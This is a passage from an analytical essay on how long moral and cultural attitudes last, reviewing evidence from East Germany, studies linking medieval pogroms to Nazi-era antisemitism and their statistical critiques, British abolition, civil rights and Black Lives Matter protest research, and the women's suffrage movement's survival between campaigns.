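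About a fifth of East Germany's population moved west before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. Those who left wanted a smaller role for the state than even West Germans did, so their departure would have widened the gap between East and West without changing anyone's mind. Their departure also weakens the evidence from age, because only people alive before 1961 could have left in this wave, so the older cohorts would have lost the most opponents of state provision.

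Becker and colleagues still conclude that communism had an effect, though perhaps a smaller one than many studies report. Old regional differences don't explain why political attitudes began to converge once East and West Germans lived under the same system. There is also evidence from within East Germany. People near the border with the West had suffered forced relocations and frequent controls, and the successor to the Communist Party later did worse there than elsewhere in the East, although the communist vote before the war had if anything been higher near the border.

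Attitudes to women's roles are closer to the moral questions that campaigners care about. After reunification, East Germans were more likely than West Germans to hold egalitarian views, and Becker and colleagues cite research that found no sign of convergence. But in 1925 the share of women working outside the home was already 6 percentage points higher in the East, so some of the difference in attitudes probably predates communism.

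### The people taught and their children

People may hold a view for 60 years without passing it on to their children. Most children of Germans born in the 1930s were born after 1950, and people born after 1950 were only about a third as likely as the 1930s cohort to be committed antisemites. The excess antisemitism of the 1930s cohort therefore seems to have lasted through their own lives much better than it passed to the next generation. This evidence is indirect, because Voigtländer and Voth did not match these children to their parents.

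Some of the prejudice may have been passed on locally. History News Network reports that Voigtländer and Voth found an "echo effect", in which younger residents of the same areas were also more antisemitic, even after allowing for the areas' earlier antisemitism. They may have learned the prejudice from their parents or older neighbours, or something else about the area may have influenced both generations.

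For East Germany, the 2017 survey included almost 900 people born between 1990 and 1999, who had never lived in a divided country. Those with at least one parent from the East were more likely to want the state to support families and the old. Being born in the East made no detectable difference after accounting for the parents' origins. In both parts of the country, the young people's views also resembled those of their own parents. These results suggest that the attitude passed down mainly within families.

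But the evidence for this is thin. Only the result for families met the usual standard of statistical significance. The result for the old narrowly missed it, and there was no clear difference on the other three questions. Most people born in the East also have Eastern parents, so a sample this small can't reliably separate the influence of home from that of the surrounding society.

### Could a campaign outlast a regime?

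A dictatorship can reach far more people than a charity, but reach mainly determines the size of the first difference, *D*₀. A small campaign could still have a higher retention rate, *r*, and so a more lasting effect.

Attitudes changed by advocacy may last longer than those taught by a regime. When a regime falls, its successors often discredit its values and teach the opposite, as the Allies did in Germany. A successful campaign is more likely to leave behind sympathetic laws, organisations and teachers. People who chose a view may also defend it better than people who had to profess it, and may be more willing to teach it to their children. If Voigtländer and Voth are right about denazification, coercion can even make people resist what they are taught.

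But people don't always reject what a hated regime taught them. In 2018 the Socio-Economic Panel asked people who had grown up in East Germany about their lives there. Some recalled joining the protests or opposition movements of 1989 and 1990, and had not been party members or worked in politically sensitive state jobs. In 1997 this group had been more favourable to state provision than West Germans on four of the five questions. They may have thought of state provision as ordinary decency rather than as communist doctrine. No study has compared people who were persuaded of a value with people who had it imposed on them, so the idea that values last longer when people are persuaded of them remains a reasonable guess.

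## Claims that attitudes persist for centuries

The German and Chinese studies cover a few decades, but some economists argue that hatred of Jews survived in particular German towns from the Black Death until the 1920s, and that the slave trade left some African peoples less trusting than others to this day. If differences between communities can last that long, a campaigner might reasonably hope to influence people born centuries from now. However, critics think chance could explain many of these findings.

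### How a persistence study works

A persistence study links the distant past of a place or people to much later outcomes in the same place or group. According to Sevilla, the researcher first shows that a historical exposure, such as slave raiding, is correlated with a modern outcome, such as mistrust. The researcher must then rule out a common cause, ideally with a natural experiment, meaning something that changed the exposure but did not otherwise affect the outcome.

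Finally, the researcher has to show how the effect persisted, because a local pattern can last without anyone inheriting an attitude. In the Kaliningrad area, for example, self-employment within each industry followed much the same pattern in 2010 as in 1925, when the region was German, although Soviet settlers had replaced the German population after the war. In *Persistence – Myth and Mystery*, Voth (2020) thinks that surviving factories and infrastructure are a likelier explanation than inherited beliefs.

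The best test of this last step compares children of immigrants who grow up in the same country but whose parents come from places with different histories. If those histories still predict the children's attitudes, their families must have passed something on, though it could be genes rather than upbringing.

Nunn and Wantchekon's 2011 study, as Voth and Sevilla describe it, links the slave trade to lower trust in Africa today. Most of the people who caught slaves in Africa were African, so peoples who suffered many raids may have learned to distrust outsiders, neighbours and even relatives, and taught their children to do the same. When Sevilla reran the analysis, each standard deviation of exposure to the slave trade went with 0.19 standard deviations less trust in 2005. To test whether the slave trade caused the distrust, Nunn and Wantchekon used distance from the coast, where the slave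 ships loaded, as a natural experiment. This works only if distance from the coast affects trust in no other way, which is doubtful because ports also brought trade and colonial officials.

Poverty complicates the third step. The slave trade may have made some regions poorer, and poverty may cause mistrust, so people there could be mistrustful because they are poor now. Nunn and Wantchekon therefore looked at Africans who had moved away. Those whose ancestors came from heavily raided areas were still less trusting, which suggests that they carried the attitude with them. Voth considers this test crucial but imperfect, because someone who moved as an adult could still be affected by childhood poverty.

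### Towns that killed their Jews

When the plague reached Germany in 1348, rumours spread that Jews had poisoned the wells, and many towns murdered their Jewish residents. In *Persecution Perpetuated*, Voigtländer and Voth (2011) asked whether the same towns were more hostile to Jews nearly six centuries later. Of the 299 towns they found with a confirmed Jewish community at the time of the plague, 218 (73 per cent) carried out a pogrom. They assumed that antisemitism had been weaker in the other 81.

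Violent attacks on Jews were rare in the 1920s. Among 294 of these towns, 19 had one, and 18 of the 19 had also had a pogrom during the plague. Attacks occurred in 8.4 per cent of the towns with a medieval pogrom and 1.3 per cent of the others. In the 1928 election, when the Nazi Party was still small and openly campaigned on antisemitism, it won about 1.5 percentage points more of the vote in towns with a medieval pogrom. In 1938, 95 per cent of those towns damaged or destroyed their synagogue, compared with 82 per cent of the others.

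Voigtländer and Voth got similar results when they compared each town only with nearby towns that had a different history. The people of Wertheim killed the town's Jews, while those of Königheim, about 10 kilometres away, did not. In 1928 the Nazis won 8.1 per cent of the vote in Wertheim and 1.6 per cent in Königheim. The link with voting had disappeared by 1933, when the party was attracting millions of people for other reasons.

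Jews had largely disappeared from Germany by the end of the fifteenth century and did not return until the seventeenth, so if prejudice against them survived, it did so for long periods when few Jews lived there. Voigtländer and Voth mention passion plays, church sculptures and printed tracts that may have sustained it.

They also looked for places where the prejudice had faded. In towns that had belonged to the Hanseatic League, an alliance built on long-distance trade, a medieval pogrom did not predict antisemitism in the twentieth century. The link was also weaker in towns that had grown faster than the median since 1750. A trading town would have had more to lose from hostility to outsiders, and newcomers to a growing town had not grown up with the local prejudice. The abstract of the published version, *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), repeats both findings. Both are plausible, but Sevilla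 thinks the samples were probably too small to support them; only 34 of the 299 towns were Hanseatic.

Under the retention formula, persistence for this long would be extraordinary. The 579 years from 1349 to 1928 are about 19 generations. Suppose that everyone in one town hated Jews in 1349 and nobody in another did. At a retention rate of 0.7, that gap of 100 points would have shrunk to 0.1 points by 1928, and even at 0.9 it would have shrunk to 13. So either people passed on the hatred with very little loss, which the family transmission model allows if parents on both sides teach equally well, or something in the towns kept renewing it. By contrast, Germans born in the 1930s seem not to have passed on most of their extra antisemitism to the next generation. But their children grew up in a society that taught the opposite, while churches and pamphlets went on teaching much the same prejudice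 for centuries after the plague.

### Ploughs, the Church and Italian cities

Another well-known study, Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013), found that fewer women have paid work in countries where people's ancestors farmed with ploughs. Ploughing takes upper-body strength, so it may have given men more power in the household, and the resulting ideas about women's place may have persisted after people left farming. Voth points out that the argument would be stronger if someone showed that these countries already had more unequal gender roles in, say, 1900.

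Schulz and colleagues (2019) argue that the western Church broke up extended families during the Middle Ages, and that people in countries where it was influential for longer are more individualistic today. Sevilla rates this as the strongest correlation of the seven studies in the review, but no natural experiment supports it.

Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2016) claim that Italian cities that governed themselves in the Middle Ages still have more civic spirit. Their measures include how much students cheat in national maths exams. They used whether a city had a bishop as a natural experiment. They argue that self-government taught citizens to believe in their own ability to get things done. Sevilla could not reproduce some of their results and found evidence against this explanation.

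### Why unrelated maps match

Nearby places tend to resemble each other in almost everything, from rainfall to religion. Statisticians call this spatial autocorrelation. Because each town partly repeats its neighbours, 250 towns provide fewer than 250 independent pieces of evidence. Many things also vary gradually across a whole country. In Italy, for example, the north differs from the south in many ways, and any two of these differences will be correlated even if neither has affected the other.

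Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, demonstrate the problem with an artificial map. They scattered 250 imaginary towns over a square and gave each town a "historical" value and a "modern" value. Each value varied smoothly across the map, but the two were unrelated. They then tested for a link using a common method that ignores the distance between towns. It should have reported a significant link in about 5 per cent of trials, but did so in 38 per cent.

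Conley and Kelly then re-examined one leading result from each of 30 persistence studies in prominent journals. They added flexible controls for broad geographic patterns and grouped the places into a few large regions, usually four. They calculated the uncertainty from the differences between regions, instead of treating each town or country as separate evidence. Most of the original studies had reported *p*-values of around 0.001 or less, meaning that a link so strong would appear by chance about once in a thousand times or less often. After the corrections, only 2 of the 30 results were significant at the 5 per cent level, and 2 more at 10 per cent. Those two were from the pogrom study and Giuliano and Nunn's study of ancestral climates.

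| Historical exposure | Later outcome | Sevilla's correlation (standard deviations) | Conley and Kelly's *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plague pogroms | Antisemitism, 1920s to 1940s | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Slave trade | Trust | −0.19 | 0.58 |
| Plough | Women's paid work | −0.32 | 0.18 |
| Western Church | Individualism | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Italian self-government | Civic spirit | 0.37 | not examined |

If none of the 30 claimed effects were real, chance alone would produce one or two significant results at the 5 per cent level and about three at the 10 per cent level, which is close to what Conley and Kelly found. But they say they have not disproved the claims. With so few regions, only a strong and consistent effect can pass the test, and many real ones would fail. They write that the legacies of history may be overwhelming or trivial, but "we just cannot tell with the data at hand."

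The full list of *p*-values is a little more encouraging than the headline result. If none of the effects were real, about half of the 30 *p*-values should be above 0.5, but only 5 are. Some effects may be real but too uncertain to confirm. Or economists may have written papers about pairs of maps that happened to match unusually well, which would lower the *p*-values even if every link were a coincidence.

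The result linking the slave trade to mistrust changed the most. It easily held up under simple controls for latitude and longitude, and collapsed only when Conley and Kelly used their more flexible controls and allowed for the three main cities of western Nigeria. They warn that the failure of one regression doesn't mean the others in the same paper would fail, so their test leaves open whether the comparison of people who moved away would hold up.

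### Voth's defence

Voth's essay responds to a paper Kelly wrote alone in 2019. Voth accused Kelly of testing each study at its weakest point, by picking the simplest analysis and, for the pogroms, the most fragile of several outcomes. For example, Becker and Woessmann had argued that Protestantism raised literacy in nineteenth-century Prussia because Protestants wanted people to read the Bible. In their simplest analysis, random maps predicted education better than religion did 56 per cent of the time. In their most demanding one, which compared counties within the same district, they did so only 1 per cent of the time. Voth concluded that most authors had already dealt with the problem and that standard corrections were good enough.

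This was a strong reply to the 2019 paper but is a weaker one to its successor. Conley and Kelly tested analyses that included each study's full set of controls, and the *p*-value for Protestantism and literacy was still 0.12. Voth had recommended a standard correction that Timothy Conley, now one of the critics, devised in 1999. The new paper shows that it still produces too many false discoveries when places resemble each other over long distances. Voth's complaint about outcomes still has some force, because Conley and Kelly tested only one result per study.

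Voth also finds persistence studies most believable when they compare like with like, such as antisemitism in the past and antisemitism today, because parents are known to pass attitudes to their children. Voth is much more sceptical of studies that link very different things. One of them found that a region's technology in 1000 BC predicts its income today, although it is a poor predictor of technology and income at the time of Christ. It is hard to see how early technology could affect income today without also affecting the centuries in between.

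### The dispute over the pogroms

Guinnane and Hoffman (2025), in *Persistence and Historical Evidence*, found that the pogrom study's result for the 1928 election depends on a few unusual towns. Of the 16 towns where the Nazi vote most exceeded the statistical model's prediction, 14 were in Bavaria. In an analysis of the median town, which gives less weight to extreme cases, the estimated effect of a medieval pogrom fell from 1.4 percentage points to 0.3, and the smaller estimate could easily be due to chance.

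They argue that the link between medieval pogroms and Nazi voting is a coincidence. Fourteenth-century Bavaria was divided among many rulers, and Jews were in more danger where no single authority had enough to gain from protecting them. Finley and Koyama's *Plague, Politics, and Pogroms* also found that persecution during the plague was worse where power was fragmented. Six centuries later, Hitler's party started in Bavaria and was best organised there. In 1928 the party averaged 8.8 per cent of the vote in Bavarian districts and 2.3 per cent elsewhere. On their account, Bavaria therefore had towns with both a pogrom and a high Nazi vote, without one having led to the other.

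The history of individual towns suggests that a pogrom is a poor measure of what residents believed. In Regensburg a crowd gathered to attack the Jews in 1349, but the mayor, council and leading citizens stopped it. Voigtländer and Voth's method counts Regensburg as less antisemitic, though its leaders, rather than its residents' attitudes, may explain why it had no pogrom. Guinnane and Hoffman also found that towns with a medieval pogrom gave the liberal DDP, a party with strong Jewish support, about 1 percentage point more of their vote in 1924. This suggests that these towns differed from others in ways that had little to do with antisemitism.

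In *Reply to Guinnane and Hoffman*, a response to a 2023 draft of the critique, Voigtländer and Voth accuse their critics of "reverse p-hacking", or trying one analysis after another until a significant result disappears. They reran their own analysis without Bavaria and called the results "near-identical". That is fair for some outcomes. A medieval pogrom still raised the chance of an attack on the synagogue by 13.5 points, compared with 12.4 points with Bavaria included, and hostile letters to a Nazi newspaper were as strongly linked to pogroms as before. But the effect on the Nazi vote fell by half, from 1.4 points to 0.7, and was no longer significant. Voigtländer and Voth are right that the difference between the two estimates could itself be chance, so the data can't show whether the effect depends on Bavaria.

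Guinnane and Hoffman accept that the synagogue result is statistically robust, but argue that the government and the Nazi Party organised the attacks of 1938, so the damage is weak evidence of what ordinary residents felt. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the party's men would have been more thorough in towns whose residents had killed Jews in 1349.

Joseph Francis has since challenged the data themselves, using large language models to reread the historical sources and reclassify the towns. In *Persistence Perpetuated, Response to Joseph Francis*, Voigtländer and Voth (2026) say that Francis's version changes about 8 per cent of the classifications and contains many mistakes of language and history. They report that most of their results, and a combined measure of antisemitism, remain significant even if they accept all his changes.

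Medieval and modern violence against Jews seem more likely than not to be linked in some way. The link still appears for at least some outcomes in several reanalyses, including the strictest comparisons of neighbouring towns. But it is small and uncertain, and Sevilla found that only one of the outcomes remained significant after correcting for the number that Voigtländer and Voth had tested. The evidence that an inherited attitude explains the link, rather than some lasting feature of the towns' politics, is even weaker.

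### How large the effects are, and whether they fade

Sevilla reviewed the studies to find out whether cultural interventions, such as getting people to value truth and cooperation more, could affect the long-term future. The simple average of the studies' correlations was 0.28 standard deviations of outcome per standard deviation of exposure. The estimates that used natural experiments to isolate a causal effect averaged 0.11. A change of 0.28 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 61st, and a change of 0.11 would move them to about the 54th.

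Sevilla calls these averages naive. They combine very different exposures and outcomes, and they are probably too high because small studies tend to be published when chance has inflated their results. Sevilla estimates that the plough study could have overstated the true effect about ninefold, if that effect is no larger than related research suggests.

Most persistence studies measure the past once and the present once, so they can't show whether an effect has been fading. Sevilla had to leave that question open. A difference found in both 1349 and 1928 might have shrunk slowly between those years, or disappeared and then returned, as Greek hostility to Germany did during the debt crisis.

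Something similar seems to have happened in Austria over a much longer period. Ochsner and Roesel studied places that Ottoman armies had plundered on their way to Vienna in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. For most of the twentieth century, these places were no more right-wing than others. In 2005 the far-right Freedom Party began campaigning against Turkish membership of the European Union, and its support rose more in the plundered places than elsewhere. Anyone who compared only the plundering with recent elections would conclude that hostility to Turks had lasted for more than 300 years. Voth thinks that politicians revived a memory that street names and town crests had preserved.

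Researchers can avoid this mistake by measuring an effect at several dates. Suesse and Jerven (2025) did this for African institutions in *On the Persistence of Persistence*. They found that the effects of early population density and the identity of the European coloniser did not persist, while their results for slave exports fitted the usual theory better. They conclude that researchers should measure persistence instead of assuming it. Nobody seems to have done the same for a moral attitude over several centuries.

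### Could a campaign last as long?

Even if all these studies were correct, they would show only that some attitudes can last for centuries. They can't show that most do, or give a typical retention rate, because economists look for traces of the past that are still visible and seldom publish papers about those that have disappeared. Voth gives the example of witch-hunting. There is good reason to expect places that persecuted more witches to treat women worse today, but Voth knows of no paper that shows this, perhaps because researchers looked and found nothing.

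The exposures were also very unlike advocacy. Slave raiding went on for centuries, and ploughing was a way of making a living. The Church's effort to change how people married was the closest to a moral campaign, but the Church had up to a thousand years and the power to punish. Economists could learn more from places where campaigners settled, such as the American towns that took in the Forty-Eighters, refugees from the failed German revolutions of 1848.

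The pogrom study is even further from a test of advocacy, because it does not measure exposure to anything that might have changed attitudes. Voigtländer and Voth use the killings as a sign of which towns were already antisemitic, and nobody knows what had made them so. At best, the study shows that an existing attitude lasted. Their findings about trade and newcomers may be more useful to a modern campaigner, but they are discouraging. Most of the towns in their data had at most a few thousand people in the Middle Ages, and few residents moved away or married outsiders. If local attitudes faded in the places that traded and grew, they will probably fade faster in a modern city, where many adults grew up somewhere else.

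## Abolition and civil rights: what the campaigns left behind

In 1787 twelve men, nine of them Quakers, formed a committee in London to end the British slave trade. Five years later Parliament received 519 petitions against the trade, with about 390,000 signatures. It banned the trade in 1807 and, after another wave of petitions, passed an act in 1833 to end slavery in most of the empire. The act applied to about 800,000 people, most of whom had to keep working for their former owners as unpaid "apprentices" until 1838. The owners received £20 million in compensation, about 40 per cent of the government's annual spending.

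Abolition is a better guide for campaigners than pogroms or plough use, because abolitionists set out to change a moral attitude and it did change. But historians disagree about how much of that change the abolitionists caused.

### Would slavery have ended anyway?

Christopher Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006), a history of how the British abolition movement began, argues that disliking slavery did not naturally lead people to campaign against it. Many educated Britons already thought slavery wrong in the 1760s, but hardly any proposed to do anything about it. During the American Revolution, British writers mocked slaveholders who demanded liberty, and Americans replied that British merchants had sold them the slaves. Defeat left many Britons anxious to prove their nation's virtue, and opposing the slave trade became a way to earn what Brown calls moral capital. Small groups of Quakers and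 evangelical Anglicans, who had religious aims of their own, turned this mood into a campaign. Brown suggests that if the American colonies had stayed in the empire, mainland and Caribbean planters would have formed a much stronger lobby, and the movement might have come later or not at all.

William MacAskill draws on this history in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) to argue that the end of slavery was contingent, a claim that plays a large role in longtermist arguments for working on values. He takes seriously the possibility that a technologically advanced world could have kept slavery to this day. Brown's evidence is much better on when slavery ended than on whether it would have ended at all. Showing that slavery would have survived until now would require ruling out every other campaign that might have arisen in two centuries, and it's hard to see what evidence could do that.

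The best-known rival account is economic. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up slavery when the Caribbean colonies were in decline and no longer necessary to industrial capitalism. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave trade and the plantations were still thriving when Parliament banned the trade in 1807. Ending the trade and suppressing it abroad also cost Britain nearly 2 per cent of national income a year for sixty years, according to a 1999 estimate by Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape. A weaker version of Williams's argument survives, since the planters had lost much of their political influence by 1833, which made them easier to defeat.

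Enslaved people also fought for their own freedom. The revolt that began in Saint-Domingue in 1791 destroyed the richest slave colony in the world and created Haiti. At the end of 1831, tens of thousands of enslaved people rebelled in Jamaica, and the authorities executed more than 300 of them. The Jamaican revolt persuaded many people in Britain that slavery could not continue peacefully, and Parliament voted to end it less than two years later. A large Jamaican revolt in 1760 had no such effect. By 1831, however, Britain had an antislavery movement ready to use news of the revolt, so revolt and campaigning probably each made the other more effective.

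Opinion was turning against slavery in several countries at once. Pennsylvania passed a law for gradual abolition in 1780, and Denmark decided in 1792 to end its slave trade. This suggests that the London committee was part of a wider moral change that would have reached Britain without it. The Netherlands is a problem for this view. It was Protestant, commercial and comparatively free, but it never had a mass movement against slavery, and it did not free the people enslaved in its Caribbean colonies until 1863.

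If Britain without the campaign would have abolished slavery when the Netherlands did, the campaigners brought abolition forward by about thirty years. But the Dutch had Britain's example, and Britain had pressed them to give up the slave trade. Without the British campaign they might have waited longer, so thirty years is more likely to be too low than too high. The campaign probably had a large effect on when slavery ended, and perhaps a smaller one on whether it would ever have ended.

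### What lasted after 1838

The judgement that slavery is wrong has lasted well. No serious party in Britain has proposed to bring it back since abolition, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights condemned it in 1948, and in 1981 Mauritania became the last country to abolish it. Even people who wanted to force others to work came to insist that they were not proposing slavery.

Popular enthusiasm for the cause did not last nearly as well. In 1846 Parliament began to remove the duties that had protected sugar grown by free workers from competition with slave-grown sugar from Cuba and Brazil. Abolitionists split over the change because many of them also believed in free trade and cheap food for the poor. British mills bought most of their cotton from the American South. Families had once given up slave-grown sugar, but Britain now depended on slave-grown goods, and no petition drive matched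 the scale of the one in 1833.

Sympathy for the freed people also faded. In 1849 the essayist Thomas Carlyle attacked them in print as idle and said they should be forced to work. After a protest at Morant Bay in Jamaica turned violent in 1865, Governor Edward Eyre's forces killed more than 400 people. John Stuart Mill led a committee that tried to have Eyre prosecuted for murder, but Carlyle, Dickens and Tennyson took Eyre's side, and the prosecutions failed.

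Planters replaced enslaved workers with indentured ones, who signed contracts for several years and could go to prison for breaking them. Abolitionists protested, and the authorities in India suspended indentured emigration in the late 1830s but allowed it to resume in the 1840s. More than a million Indians went overseas under this system before recruitment ended in 1917. In the 1920s, British colonial governments in Africa were still forcing people to build roads and carry loads.

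Some of the apparent decay may reflect a wider sympathy that never formed. Many of the people who signed the petitions may have wanted to end slavery without ever regarding the enslaved as equals. Nobody polled them, so no retention rate can be calculated for either attitude. But the signatures of 1833 were a poor guide to later opposition to forced labour in general.

### The Forty-Eighters

Statistical studies of later campaigns can make the comparison that is missing for British abolition. One follows the Forty-Eighters, German revolutionaries who went into exile in the United States. They took little part in politics for their first few years. After Congress reopened in 1854 the dispute over slavery in the western territories, they began to campaign against slavery in newspapers, speeches and social clubs.

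Dippel and Heblich (2018), in *Leadership in Social Networks*, compared Union Army enlistment in towns where Forty-Eighters lived between 1856 and 1860 with enlistment in other northern towns. Nearly all Union soldiers were volunteers. Having at least one Forty-Eighter in town raised enlistment by about ten men per hundred, roughly 80 per cent of the average town's thirteen. The version published in 2021 gave a smaller increase of about two thirds.

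A town that is turning against slavery will produce antislavery leaders of its own, who may be a sign of the change rather than its cause. This is less of a concern with the Forty-Eighters, who had become leaders before they arrived. They might still have chosen to live in sympathetic towns, but their biographies suggest that most went wherever they could find work. Some moved again later, when politics may have mattered more to them, so Dippel and Heblich also predicted where the exiles would live from each town's distance to the nearest place where a Forty-Eighter had first settled. The results were similar. But as with distance from the coast in the slave trade study, nearness to these places could have affected enlistment in other ways.

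Enlistment is also an imperfect measure of moral attitudes. Men joined to save the Union, to keep up with their friends, or because a speaker had stirred them. But volunteers from Forty-Eighter towns enlisted earlier than others, which fits a stronger commitment to ending slavery, since historians think early volunteers cared most about it.

The more important result for persistence concerns a civil rights organisation founded in 1909, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP). Towns that had been home to Forty-Eighters had a better chance of getting an NAACP branch, and got one sooner. Dippel and Heblich cautiously take this as a sign of a lasting change in social norms. It is one of the few findings to link a known group of campaigners to a related outcome about two generations later.

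But a few dozen committed people can start an NAACP branch, so the result is weak evidence of what most of the town thought. The Forty-Eighters also helped to found German-language newspapers and gymnastic clubs called Turner Societies. If these made residents better at organising, they might have formed more associations of every kind, including an NAACP branch, while holding typical views on race.

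### Confounding in the civil rights study

In a 2018 study, Soumyajit Mazumder compared the attitudes of white people in American counties where the *New York Times* had reported a civil rights protest between 1960 and 1965 with those in counties where it had not. In surveys from 2006 to 2011, white people in the protest counties were about 2 percentage points more likely to support affirmative action. They were also more likely to call themselves Democrats and expressed less resentment of Black Americans. Mazumder concluded that the protests had changed local attitudes for half a century.

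Biggs, Barrie and Andrews (2020), in *Did local civil rights protest liberalize whites' racial attitudes?*, object that Mazumder's study left out college education. Students were central to the movement, so protests were more common near colleges. With Mazumder's controls included, a county with 100 college students in 1960 had a 6 per cent chance of a reported protest, and one with 25,000 had a 62 per cent chance. White residents of counties that had many students and graduates in 1960 are also more liberal today, even compared with white people elsewhere who have the same education.

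An invented example shows how this can create an effect out of nothing. Take 100 college counties, where 30 per cent of white residents support affirmative action, and 100 other counties, where 25 per cent do. Protests took place in 80 of the college counties and 20 of the others, and changed nobody's mind. Average support in the protest counties is then:

(80 × 30 + 20 × 25) / 100 = 29 per cent

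In the counties without protests it is:

(20 × 30 + 80 × 25) / 100 = 26 per cent

A researcher who ignored colleges would attribute a 3-point difference to the protests, but that difference would disappear if they compared college counties only with each other.

Some of Mazumder's analyses controlled for the typical resident's years of schooling, but this is a poor guide to how many students a county has. When Biggs and colleagues added the number of students, the share of graduates and several other county characteristics, the estimated effect of protest on support for affirmative action fell from 2.0 points to 1.1, and chance could easily explain the remaining effect. They tried 486 combinations of controls, and the effect was never significant at the usual 5 per cent level. They also tested three measures of protest against three measures of attitudes. Only one of the nine results was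 significant, a link between a higher number of protests and lower racial resentment.

This removes most of the reason to believe in the local effect, but it doesn't show there was none. The estimate was positive in all 486 analyses, and its margin of error runs from about −0.3 to 2.5 points, which includes Mazumder's original figure. The record of protests is also incomplete. Of 64 southern counties that had sit-ins in the spring of 1960, 20 had no protest of any kind reported in the *New York Times* during those months. Counting such counties as protest-free would usually make a real effect look smaller.

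### Fourteen recent waves

For recent protests, researchers have daily surveys and nearly complete lists of events. Gethin and Pons (2024), in *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, studied 14 waves of protest in the United States between 2017 and 2022, on subjects including climate change, gun control, immigration and women's rights. The protests drew much attention online but had minimal effects on almost everything else. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, reports that the number of tweets about a protest's subject returned to its usual level after about ten days, and the share of people who named the subject among the country's most important problems did so after three or four months.

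Gethin and Pons looked for changes in opinion both nationally and in the counties where people had protested. In the county comparison, they could rule out an average shift in policy views of more than 1 percentage point. National opinion didn't move noticeably after marches planned months ahead, which are the best test because no dramatic event had set them off. The size of a protest doesn't seem decisive. The Women's March of January 2017 drew more than four million people but had no consistent effect on opinion.

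The exception was the Black Lives Matter protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd in May 2020. Liberal answers to questions about race rose by about 4 points nationally. The latest version of the study adds that the protests increased support for the Democratic Party and led politicians to do more on racial issues. It suggests that disruptive protest works better than orderly marches, but one case is weak evidence for that.

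It is also unclear whether the protests or the killing itself moved opinion, since millions of people had watched the killing on video. The rise in counties with protests was only 1 or 2 points larger than elsewhere, and this difference disappeared in some analyses. Reny and Newman (2021), in *The Opinion-Mobilizing Effect of Social Protest against Police Violence*, found that liberal and less prejudiced Americans quickly came to think worse of the police and to see more discrimination against Black people. According to Gethin and Pons, Reny and Newman found no larger shift where there had been more protest.

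### How long did the exception last?

Much of it had gone within months. Horowitz, Cox and Hurst (2025), in *Views of Race, Policing and Black Lives Matter*, report these figures for American adults:

| Per cent who | 2019 | June 2020 | September 2020 | 2023 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support Black Lives Matter | – | 67 | 55 | 51 | 52 |
| Say the country has not gone far enough on equal rights for Black people | 45 | – | 49 | – | 43 |

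The second question is more useful because it has a figure from before the killing. The share rose by 4 points, then fell to 2 points below its starting level by 2025. Support for Black Lives Matter partly reflects opinions of an organisation and its tactics, so someone could withdraw it while still thinking that the police treat Black people unfairly. But views of the police had also become more positive by 2023.

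PsyPost's *Black Lives Matter protests in 2020 triggered rapid but fleeting decline* describes a study in which implicit bias against Black people also fell quickly after the protests and then returned. By contrast, Democracy Fund's 2024 report *Pushed and Pulled* found that attitudes stayed fairly stable after Donald Trump left office in 2021, with only a very modest decline in liberal views among Democrats. It attributes the liberal shift from 2016 to 2020 largely to Democrats' reaction to Trump, and only partly to the events of 2020. This shift, which built up over four years, seems to have lasted better than the sudden change in implicit bias in the summer of 2020.

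Young people may have kept more of the change in attitudes. In *Generational Imprints*, a draft from 2025, Keskintürk measured how unfavourably white Americans saw the police, on a scale from 0 to 1. After the killing, the average rose by 0.12 among people aged 18 to 24 and by 0.02 among those over 50. The older group moved back towards its earlier views within months, but the younger group did not. In a separate survey, young people were still unusually likely to feel unsafe around the police in 2022. The impressionable years hypothesis predicts this pattern. Gethin and Pons also cite a study of the first Earth Day, in 1970, which found a lasting effect on environmental attitudes only among people who had been of school age at the time.

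However, the shift was almost entirely among young Democrats, at 0.19, compared with 0.01 among young Republicans. *Generational Imprinting* (2026), the revised paper, follows opinion to 2024 and concludes that the events of 2020 produced a generation divided by party. As this generation replaces its elders, average opinion may move a little against the police, but the two parties will probably move further apart.

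### A national norm and a local trace

A movement can change opinion across a whole country and leave little or no difference between places. Suppose the protests of the 1960s raised white support for equal treatment by 12 points in the counties where they took place and by 10 points in the others, where people saw them on television. A study like Mazumder's would find only the 2-point difference. It would find the same difference if the protests had raised support by 2 points where they happened and not at all elsewhere, so it can't distinguish a large national effect from a small local one.

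British abolition looks like a national success of this kind. More than 10,000 people in Manchester signed a petition against the slave trade in the campaign's first winter, but we wouldn't expect people there today to condemn slavery more firmly than people from towns that sent no petition. A local trace of a campaign can also survive without being strong evidence about the norm, as may be true of the NAACP branches.

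Whether a moral change seems to have lasted also depends on which norm is measured. Mazumder's study measured support for affirmative action, a disputed remedy. Only about a quarter of white people without a degree supported it, and almost a third of those with one. The civil rights movement's position on simpler principles, such as the right to marry someone of another race, has become close to universal. Similarly, the British went on condemning slavery after 1838 but did much less for the people who had been enslaved, or for the indentured workers who replaced them. A principle may be easier to keep once its supporters no longer have to give anything up for it. Indenture ended only after a new campaign, led mostly by Indians, had made it a separate moral issue.

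## Women's suffrage: how a movement survives between campaigns

The American women's suffrage movement shrank quickly after the Nineteenth Amendment secured votes for women in August 1920. The largest suffrage organisation had two million members, according to Wikipedia's *Women's suffrage in the United States*. It disbanded after the victory, and many of its members joined what became the League of Women Voters (Cobble, 2009, *Women and Politics, 1920–70*). The smaller and more militant National Woman's Party, led by Alice Paul, carried on. It had about 60,000 members in the last years of the suffrage campaign, 4,000 in 1945 and 1,400 in 1952, of whom only about 200 were active.

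By 1970 the United States had a mass women's movement again. Sociologists call the quiet period between such movements abeyance. *Abeyance* (Taylor and Crossley 2022) defines it as "a holding pattern" in which a movement survives in a hostile environment, linking one period of mass activity to the next. An opinion poll would not detect this kind of persistence, because 200 people are far too few to affect a national average.

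### What the core preserved

The sociologist Verta Taylor applied the idea to the National Woman's Party in a 1989 article, *Social Movement Continuity*, after writing a history of the period with Leila Rupp, *Survival in the Doldrums* (1987). In the late 1940s the press mocked feminism, and a widely read book called feminists neurotic. Taylor identified five features that helped the party survive:

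| Feature | In the National Woman's Party | What it preserved |
|---|---|---|
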